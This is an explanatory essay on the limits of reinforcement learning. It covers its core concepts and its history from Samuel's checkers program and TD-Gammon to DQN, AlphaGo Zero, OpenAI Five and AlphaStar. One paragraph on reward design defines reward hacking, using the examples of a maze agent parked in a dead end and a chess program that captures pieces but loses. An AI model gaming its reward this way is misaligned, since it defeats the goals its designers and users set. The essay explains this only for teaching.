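# The limits of reinforcement learning: generalisation, sample efficiency and repeated hype, from checkers to reasoning models

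## What reinforcement learning is, and where its difficulty comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher numbers. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots, and more recently to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

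In reinforcement learning, striking results have repeatedly raised hopes that the same methods would lead to general machine intelligence, then proved hard to extend. Usually the system needed an enormous amount of experience to learn, and its skill did not carry over to new situations. Both problems follow from how reinforcement learning works.

### The parts of the problem

If a program has to find its way out of a maze, the program is the *agent* and the maze is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes which square it is on (its *state*) and moves north, south, east or west (its *action*). Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by assigning probabilities to the actions, such as 70% north and 30% east at a given junction. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, which here is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every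 other step. One complete attempt, from entrance to exit, is an *episode*, or rollout.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode. The *return* from step t onwards adds up the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches an exit with a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84, so the shorter route has the higher return. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent has no reason to walk towards an exit it can't reach in one move.

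The *value function* is the expected return from a given state under a given policy: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]. The square next to the exit gives no reward itself, but its value is high because a reward usually follows.

### Learning from reward instead of from answers

Most machine learning works from labelled examples. In *supervised learning* a person supplies, for example, thousands of photographs with the correct label on each, and the program can compare every guess with the correct label. The equivalent in the maze would be a list of the correct turn at each junction, which a reinforcement learner does not have. If it turns north and gets a reward of 0, it cannot tell whether east would have been better.

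In reinforcement learning, the data also depend on what the learner does. A supervised learner sees the same photographs whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the squares its policy takes it to. If the policy never goes east, the agent collects no data about what is there.

*Policy-gradient* methods, a widely used family of learning rules, adjust the policy directly. The policy contains adjustable numbers, written θ (in a neural network, its weights). After an episode the basic rule makes this change for each step t:

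θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ ln π, is the direction to move θ to make that action more probable. The return Gₜ sets how far to move, and α is a small constant called the step size. Put simply, the rule makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it.

Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and the logistic function of a single number θ gives the probability of left. If θ starts at 0, both choices are initially equally likely. With α at 0.1, an episode that goes left and earns a return of 1 raises θ to 0.05, which raises the probability of left from 50% to about 51.2%. An episode that earns a return of 0 leaves θ unchanged.

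In practice, programmers subtract a baseline from the return, often an estimate of the state's value, so that an action with a worse result than usual becomes less probable. This makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update. Murphy warns that updates can still vary so much between episodes that learning is slow. If every episode so far has returned 0, an accurate value estimate is also 0, so there is still nothing to learn from.

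### Sample efficiency and generalisation

*Sample efficiency* is how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A sample-inefficient method may need a huge number of episodes to find a good policy. That may be tolerable in a simulated maze, where an episode takes a fraction of a second, but is a serious problem for a robot arm that wears out or a task in which a person has to grade every attempt.

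*Generalisation* is good performance in situations the agent did not meet in training. The word covers several different achievements, and much confusion about reinforcement learning comes from treating them as one.

- **New starting states.** The agent trained from the entrance of one maze and now starts from a different square of the same maze.
- **New levels of the same task.** The layout of the maze is new, but the rules and the goal are the same.
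- **New tasks.** The agent learned to leave mazes and now has to stack blocks, where both the effects of its actions and the source of reward are different.

Researchers formally treat a level's layout as a hidden or visible part of the state. In *Explore-Go* (2024), the environment draws the level together with the starting state and keeps the level fixed until the episode ends. The same method can also vary the reward or how the environment responds to actions, so the border between a new level and a new task is partly a matter of convention. A maze with a different exit is an in-between case. Murphy calls a change of goal alone "multi-goal" learning and keeps "multi-task" for problems that also differ in their dynamics.

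For a long time, much of the field tested generalisation only to new states. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that research on two standard sets of problems, Atari video games and the simulated bodies of MuJoCo, evaluated policies on exactly the environment in which they had trained. In supervised learning, that would be like testing a model on its training data. The usual remedy is to train on some levels and test on others. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. The difference between the two scores is the *generalisation gap*. This measure is imperfect, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that anyone can improve generalisation as such,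 because a change that helps with one kind of novelty may hurt with another.

### Exploration, credit and the choice of reward

An agent can learn only about actions it tries, which is the problem of *exploration*. If it always takes the action that has worked best so far, it may settle on a long way out of the maze and never find the short one. If it experiments all the time, it wastes episodes on turns it already knows are bad. A common compromise is to take the best-looking action on most steps and a random one on, say, 10% of them. Another is to choose every action at random, but with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimated rewards. Murphy compares the two rules for a choice between two actions. The first rule takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time, whatever the estimates are. The second takes it 45% of the time when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, and almost never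 when they are 1 and 9. Both rules depart from the current policy one action at a time, so neither is likely to find a long, exact sequence of moves that all look unpromising.

*Credit assignment* means working out which of many actions caused a later reward. Suppose the agent leaves the maze after 40 moves, 25 of which took it round in circles. The basic policy-gradient rule makes all 40 more likely, with slightly more weight on the last ones because of the discount. The useful moves stand out only over many episodes, because they turn up in successful attempts more often than the useless ones. A good value function speeds this up. If a move takes the agent from a square worth 0.5 to one worth 0.6, the agent can credit that move before the episode ends. But the agent also has to learn the value function from the same experience.

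The designer also has to choose the reward. Without a discount, a reward of 1 at the exit gives the same return after 15 steps as after 15,000, so the return does not favour shorter routes. A penalty for every step fixes that. A harder problem is that rewards faithful to the goal are often *sparse*, meaning zero for almost every state and action. Designers can add rewards for progress, but the agent may then collect those rewards without reaching the goal. If it is rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the exit, it may learn to sit in a dead end on the other side of the wall. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may take pieces and lose the game. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent obtains a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

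### Twenty choices in a row

An artificial task shows how these difficulties combine. An agent must make 20 two-way choices in a row, and only one sequence is correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it chooses that sequence and 0 otherwise, with no feedback along the way about which choices were right.

If a task requires 20 correct choices between two options, a random policy succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. A policy that already picks the right option 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about once in eight episodes.

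| Chance of each choice being right | Chance of all 20 being right | Episodes per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 0.004% | about 27,000 |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 80% | 1.2% | about 87 |
| 90% | 12% | about 8 |

The policy-gradient rule leaves the random policy unchanged for about a million episodes, because each of them returns 0. With the step size used earlier and no discounting, the first success raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to about 51.2%, so the next success is still some 640,000 episodes away on average. The 90% policy, by contrast, gets about 120 successes in its first thousand episodes.

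A better learning rule could make more of that first success, but it can do little to shorten the wait for it. Even a systematic search that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average, which only halves the wait. Raising the agent's initial chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 90% cuts it by a factor of more than 100,000. In a task like this, the agent's starting ability therefore matters far more than its learning rule.

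If the environment marked each choice right or wrong, a single full episode would reveal the whole answer, because with two options a wrong mark identifies the right one. A single pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode. Lengthening the task from 20 choices to 100 cuts the 90% policy's success rate from about one in eight episodes to about one in 38,000, so a starting point that is good enough for a short task can be far too weak for a long one.

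### Where a good starting point comes from

For most of its history the field did not try to supply one. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018), compared the standard approach to learning a board game from a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim or the scoring, and barely winning one game after many thousands. Kurenkov argued that starting from scratch was why the approach needed so much data and produced such narrow skills. The usual defence was that human knowledge might restrict or mislead the learner. Kurenkov replied that demonstrations and instructions can inform a learner without limiting what it can discover.

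The arithmetic above supports Kurenkov's argument about data more than the one about narrowness. A policy that starts at 90% on one sequence of 20 choices has no head start on a different sequence, so prior knowledge helps with new tasks only if it is broad.

Language models get broad prior knowledge from text. They read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Pretraining* adjusts a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and produces the *base model*. A base model is already a policy in the sense used here. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different responses of 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but a base model puts most of its probability on the few that make sense. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in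 which a program checks whether the answer is right, can start from the base model.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) worked out how much depends on that starting point, using a quantity called the *coverage coefficient*. This is the largest ratio, across all possible responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. In the 20-choice task, it is about a million for the random policy and about eight for the 90% policy.

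For a simplified class of models, they proved that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model needs at least about that many draws, though the bound is lower when training strongly penalises departures from the base model. This is a limit on computation. The number of rewards needed can be much smaller if responses share known features, because the reward for one response is then evidence about others, and an algorithm can seek out the informative ones. This saves work when a person has to do the grading. The 20-choice task has no such features, so a failed sequence rules out only itself.

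According to Foster and colleagues, the most popular training methods draw responses from the current model with no explicit mechanism to favour novel ones, so a correct proof that the base model would almost never write is unlikely to appear in training.

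## Checkers, backgammon and the first disappointments, 1959 to 2000

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described one of the earliest programs to learn from its own play. Arthur Samuel gave an IBM 704 computer the rules of checkers and a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, such as how freely each side could move, but did not tell it which ones mattered or how much.

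The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose its move assuming the opponent would reply as well as possible. The score was a weighted sum of the piece advantage and 16 features from the list. The program learned by changing the weights and replacing features that seemed useless.

After each move, Samuel's checkers program compared its score for an earlier position with the score from looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the earlier score. Samuel himself fixed the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, because otherwise the program could have made all its scores agree by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board.

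In a 28-game test, one copy of the program changed its weights as it played against another copy, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games. Samuel reported that by the last seven it was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player", though it still could not win a certain endgame with two kings against one.

Learning was also erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. An early version oscillated because it compared new scores with old ones computed with outdated weights. It also gave too much credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move, and too little to the quiet moves that had prepared it.

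Samuel concluded that such methods might eventually be economical for real-life problems. But he cautioned that many economically important problems have no definite rules, and that his approach needed reprogramming for each new application. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported that a much improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

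### TD-Gammon

Samuel's program improved an estimate by moving it towards a later estimate. In 1988 Richard Sutton turned that idea into a general method, *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. Gerald Tesauro used it at IBM to train a neural network to play backgammon, as he described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

The network takes a board position and estimates the result of the game. After each move, the learning rule changes the weights w:

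w ← w + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₖ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 50%, and one move later at 62%. The earlier estimate was apparently 12 points too low. With λ at 0.7, the rule raises that estimate at full strength, the one before it at 70% strength and the one before that at 49%. At the start of training the estimates are noise, so only the end of each game provides reliable information. Over many games, that information spreads back towards the opening. When a program learns from its own later estimates instead of waiting for the result, researchers call it *bootstrapping*.

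Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, and the dice create several hundred possible continuations at every turn, so a program cannot search far ahead. Tesauro's network had to evaluate positions instead. It chose the moves for both sides, at first at random, and these early games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on expert games and which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, so the versions that played the world's best players relied partly on human knowledge of the game.

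| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | 0.03 |

Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but experts who studied the program's individual moves were also impressed. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, thought its positional judgment was far better than his own. Its analysis also persuaded tournament players to abandon a standard way of playing several opening rolls.

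The catalogue *Backgammon Books* puts TD-Gammon's early training at 300,000 games, and the encyclopaedia entry *TD-Gammon* gives 1.5 million for version 2.1. At 20 games a day, a person would need more than 200 years to play 1.5 million games.

Tesauro called TD learning a promising general-purpose technique and suggested chess, Go, robot control and financial trading as further applications. He also saw that these might be harder, because a program can play as many simulated games of backgammon as necessary, while a trader may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

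### The same recipe on chess and Go

*Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (Thrun, 1995) describes NeuroChess, a program that had much more help than Tesauro's first networks. A computer-chess expert designed its input features. A separate network, trained on 120,000 expert games, predicted how a position would look two half-moves later, which helped the program work out which features mattered. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, about 13%, against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched equally far ahead. When GNU-Chess searched twice as deep, NeuroChess won 11 games.

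Its openings were especially bad. It brought its queen to the centre within the first few moves, because it had learned from expert games that a queen in the centre correlated with winning. It had not learned that grandmasters put the queen there only when it is safe. More self-play removed the error but drastically increased training time.

Thrun also faced a version of the problem that Samuel had solved with a fixed weight. A network that rates every position as 0 gives consistent ratings at every step except the last one of each game. To keep NeuroChess from learning to rate positions this way, Thrun multiplied the learning rate for final positions by 20.

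In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski began by applying Tesauro's method to a small 9×9 board, choosing moves partly at random because Go has no dice. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. They then built the symmetries of Go into the network and trained it to predict the fate of every point on the board instead of just the final margin. The new network narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about 220 times fewer. Both networks used temporal difference learning, so the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of Go.

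The same network learned faster when it trained against Wally instead of against itself, but after about 2,000 games it began to overfit to that opponent, and its results against another program, The Many Faces of Go, got worse. After another 1,000 games, this time against Many Faces, it could reliably beat that program, though only at a low playing level.

### Was it the algorithm or the game?

Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, suspected that TD-Gammon's success was due more to the game of backgammon than to TD learning. They trained a network similar to Tesauro's, with 3,980 weights all starting at zero, by *hill-climbing*. Their program added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won enough games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. To reduce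 the effect of luck, the networks played each set of dice rolls twice, with the order of play reversed.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best run reached about 45%. Pollack and Blair thought this was roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that TD learning had not been essential.

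Pollack and Blair credited the success in backgammon to self-play and the character of the game. A program that plays itself can get stuck in a narrow set of familiar games, or learn to draw with itself forever. Backgammon has no draws, and a lucky roll can reverse the likely result until late in the game. They did not think the dice alone explained the success, because other researchers had added randomness to deterministic games without much benefit.

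Tesauro (1998) answered Pollack and Blair in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network of the same size as theirs won about 56% of its games, and a larger one won 60%. Pollack and Blair's network had won 40–45%. Tesauro estimated the gap between that and 56% at 400 to 550 tournament rating points, at least the distance from an average player to a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the network won at most 41% of its games. Its weights stayed so small that it was in effect computing a weighted sum of its inputs, as Pubeval does.

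Tesauro was right that TD learning had found something that hill-climbing missed. But his own work supports part of Pollack and Blair's case. He had found that a weighted sum of the raw board inputs is enough to play backgammon better than a typical beginner, and guessed that the same method might play chess or Go worse than a typical beginner. The basics of backgammon are unusually easy for a program to learn, and once it has learned them, it starts to win through skills it can build on.

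### Why the estimates can run away

Q-learning is a TD method that estimates the value of each action in each state. If a problem has few enough states, a program can store each of these values separately in a table. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) credits Watkins and Dayan with proving in 1992 that Q-learning converges in this case.

Backgammon has far too many states to list the value of each in a table, so a program needs *function approximation*, a formula or network with far fewer weights than there are states. Changing one weight alters the values of many states at once, which lets the program generalise but can also spread its mistakes.

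Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this could fail badly even on very simple problems. In one, an agent crosses a square to reach a corner, and the true cost of getting there is a linear function of its position. A quadratic formula can represent that function exactly, but the estimates diverged. The formula fitted the intermediate values slightly wrongly and underestimated the cost from the corner opposite the goal. The next round learned from those estimates and underestimated it further. Eventually the policy led away from the goal. A neural network diverged on two of the three problems they gave it.

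In a paper also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1995) replied with successful results on the same kinds of task. He used approximators in which each weight affects only a small region of the state space, and the agent learned from states as it visited them.

Two states and one weight are enough to produce the failure. Let the estimated value of the first state be w and that of the second 2w. Every reward is 0, so the correct answer is w = 0. The first state always leads to the second, and the TD update for that step is:

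w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w × (1 + α(2γ − 1))

With a step size α of 0.1 and a discount γ of 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 steps. The update moves the first state's value towards the second's, but the second value rises twice as fast, so the gap widens.

Suppose the episode ends after the second state. The update from that state moves its estimate, 2w, towards 0, which multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from both steps of every episode therefore multiplies w by about 0.66 per episode, and w shrinks to 0 as it should. With these numbers, the estimate diverges only if the agent learns from the first step at least six times as often as from the second.

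That kind of imbalance can arise in *off-policy* learning, where an agent evaluates one policy using data from another. Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995. The usual textbook version has seven states and eight weights, enough to represent the correct values exactly, and every reward is again 0. The data cover all seven states equally, but the policy under evaluation always moves to the same one. The weights grow without limit, even if each update averages over every state to remove all chance.

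Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that TD learning converges if the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the agent learns from states as its own policy visits them. Their fuller account, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997), linked the known failures to sampling states at frequencies unrelated to the system's own behaviour. Even when TD learning converges, their results guarantee only that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, which is a factor of 100 when γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.

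TD-Gammon's network was not a weighted sum of fixed features, so the theorem did not cover it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a contrived nonlinear formula that diverged even when the agent learned from states its own policy visited, but they left open whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way. Gordon (2000) later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that the weights in a linear version of TD-Gammon's algorithm may oscillate but stay within a bounded region.

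In their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of them fixes the two-state example. A table instead of function approximation would give the second state its own value, the actual return instead of a bootstrapped estimate would replace the moving target with 0, and data from the agent's own policy would include the second step often enough.

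Each of the three is hard to give up in practice. Large problems need function approximation, bootstrapping speeds up credit assignment, and off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old experience instead of collecting more. Josiah Hanna pointed out in a 2025 lecture on off-policy learning that researchers can also reduce an ingredient without removing it. DQN, the Atari-playing system of the 2010s, partly stabilised its learning by using a second, occasionally updated copy of the network to supply the targets.

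### Successes, and the price of a table

The approach did work outside backgammon when a good simulator was available. In 1995 Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich used TD learning to schedule the preparation of space shuttle payloads. Their network trained on problems with few jobs and beat the best existing method on larger ones, so it did generalise, though only to bigger versions of the same task.

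In 1996, Robert Crites and Barto used Q-learning with neural networks to control four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, and their controller beat the best dispatching rules they could find. Training took 60,000 hours of simulated lift time, or nearly seven years of continuous operation.

That much practice was impossible on a real helicopter. In 2003 Andrew Ng and colleagues recorded a few minutes of a human pilot's flying and fitted a simulator to the recording. They needed little real flying because they trained the controller in the simulator. The controller then hovered the real helicopter.

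Theory gives some idea of how much experience a learner needs without such help. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen proved in 2013 that, in the worst case, estimating the best achievable values to within an error ε takes about this many samples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The result assumes that the learner can try any action in any state on demand, so it leaves out the difficulty of reaching a given state.

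For a maze with 100 squares and four moves, a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 40 million samples. That figure covers the worst case, where outcomes are random and the learner must average over them. An ordinary maze takes far fewer samples, because each move always has the same effect and one try reveals it. In both cases, more states require more samples. Adding 20 on-off switches to the maze multiplies the number of states by about a million, and the bound rises by the same factor.

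No method can avoid this if each state can behave independently of all the others. Michael Littman, who has worked on reinforcement learning since the 1980s, still sees something similar in current systems. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that the amount of data they need is "exhausting", because they have to see almost all the possibilities before they can decide sensibly.

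TD-Gammon learned from far less experience than the bound requires for a table. At 60 moves a game, 1.5 million games contain about 90 million positions, fewer than one in a trillion of those that exist. It could play well in positions it had never seen because similar backgammon positions tend to have similar values, and its network could exploit that. This is less true of chess, where moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

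## Deep learning and the games that raised expectations, 2013 to 2019

After the disappointments with chess and Go, and the proofs that value estimates could diverge, most researchers kept to simpler formulas with better guarantees. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind, a London start-up, went back to neural networks. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, using only the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions.

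### Atari from pixels

DQN's network takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates the value of each joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves that falls from 100% to 10% early in training. As in earlier Q-learning, each update moves an estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

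target = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This combines all three parts of the deadly triad: a neural network, bootstrapping and off-policy data. DeepMind used two devices to keep it stable.

The first version already had *experience replay*. The program stores the last million steps of play and trains on random samples of 32. Without it, the network would train on long runs of nearly identical screens. Mnih and colleagues also wanted replay to break a feedback loop. If the network currently rates moving left highest, most new data comes from the left of the screen, and training on it can make the network's estimates less accurate. A large memory mixes in data from many earlier policies and lets the program use each step several times.

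*Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature in 2015, added a *target network* to DeepMind's program. This is a frozen copy of the network that computes the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. The two-state example from the 1990s shows why this helps. The weight w grew about 11,500-fold in 100 updates because every update also raised the target. If a frozen copy supplies the target for those 100 updates, w climbs to only 1.98 times its old value. It still diverges if nothing else changes, since it nearly doubles at each refresh, but other data have far more time to correct it.

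DeepMind measured the effects of experience replay and the target network by removing them from DQN. On Breakout, DQN scored about 317 points with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither. On Seaquest, the target network mattered slightly more than replay. The score fell from about 2,890 to 820 without the target network, and to 1,000 without replay.

In 2013, DQN beat an expert human player on three of the seven games. Researchers usually put such scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. DQN's average of 168 on Breakout, against 31 for the human, comes to about 560%. Its 1,705 on Seaquest, against 28,010, comes to 6%. Mnih and colleagues explained the weak results by saying that those games need a strategy over long stretches of time. The 2015 version played 49 games and got at least 75% of the human score on 29 of them. It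 scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before earning any points. This is much like the task of making 20 correct choices in a row.

DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a new network from scratch on each one. In 2013, the settings were also the same for every game except Space Invaders. The agent normally acted on every fourth frame, but the game's blinking lasers were invisible at that interval, so the team switched to every third frame.

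*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six later improvements to DQN. The two that mattered most were replaying surprising steps more often and using the rewards from several steps before bootstrapping, which lets a reward affect the value estimates of earlier actions sooner. Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames and ended with a median human-normalised score of 223% across 57 games, compared with DQN's 79%. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, read from the paper's chart that Rainbow passed the median human level at about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play.

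Hessel and colleagues also started the trained agents from positions that human players had reached, and Rainbow's median score fell from 223% to 153%. The games and rules were the same, so part of Rainbow's skill was specific to situations that its own play produced.

### Go and chess: search plus self-play

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. It learned from 30 million expert moves, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

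Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the exact rules and a network with random weights. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position in a simulation it follows the move a with the highest value of:

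Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached after that move in earlier simulations, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. N(a) counts how often the program has tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. The move with the highest network probability, 60%, has 80 visits and an average of 0.50, so it scores 0.57. A move with a probability of 10%, five visits and an average of 0.55 scores 0.72, so the next simulation tries that one. The search therefore starts from the network's probabilities but can end up choosing a move to which the network gave a lower probability.

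After each game, AlphaGo Zero's training moves the network's move probabilities towards the share of search visits each move received, and its evaluation towards the game's result. A basic policy-gradient learner gets one number for a whole game, while AlphaGo Zero also gets an improved set of move probabilities from the search for every position. Training on these probabilities improves the network, which in turn makes the search stronger.

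After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. However, AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn as beginners, only late in training.

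A larger version, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games, so most of the program's superhuman strength depended on looking ahead using the game's exact rules.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a slightly more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. In the 1990s, NeuroChess had rarely beaten a program much weaker than Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggested that the search method partly explains the difference. Conventional chess search looks for the single best line, so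 one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its network's errors tend to cancel out.

AlphaZero used almost the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but its skill at one game did not transfer to the others. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

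Players in Go and chess see the whole board and take turns. Dota 2, a real-time video game between two teams of five, hides most of the map, and a game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five, which made some 20,000 decisions per game without searching ahead. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it by policy gradient, with 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

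In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, and without them the win rate was 99.0%.

OpenAI Five played a somewhat simpler version of Dota 2 than people do. It could handle 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. It read about 16,000 values directly from the game instead of looking at the screen. The team also added rewards for things like collecting resources, and found these important for successful training.

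One result went against a common worry about credit assignment. Berner and colleagues continued an agent's training with a discount factor closer to 1, so that later rewards counted for more. The agent kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of decisions.

OpenAI's method needed an enormous number of new games because it learned best from those its current policy had just played. In small-scale tests, using each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. DQN, by contrast, relies on reusing experience stored in its replay memory.

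The rules also kept changing, because the publisher updated the game and OpenAI added features. Retraining from scratch every time would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the old network into each new version, in more than 20 operations that it called "surgery". The network kept its skill through these changes, but when the team trained a new agent from scratch on the last version, that agent beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

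StarCraft II, in which each player commands up to hundreds of units, looked at least as hard. Calderone, Keet and colleagues introduced the game as a research problem in their paper *StarCraft II* (2017), and their first agents reached novice level on small practice tasks. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players (*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, 2025).

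AlphaStar began by imitating human games. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that this mattered especially at the start of a match, when there is little fighting and so little feedback on the opening. DeepMind then trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Without them, self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies, each beating the last but losing to an older one. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), AlphaStar played at a high level with reinforcement learning alone, but reached Grandmaster only when training started from human demonstrations.

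### How much practice they needed

| System | Task | Experience in training | Equivalent in continuous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | One Atari game | 200 million frames | 39 days |
| Rainbow (2017) | One Atari game, to median human level | 18 million frames | 83 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go, three-day version | 4.9 million games | About 560 years, at an hour per game |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 with 17 characters | 180 days of large-scale self-play | About 45,000 years |
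| AlphaStar (January 2019) | StarCraft II | Human games, then 14 days in the league | Up to 200 years per agent |

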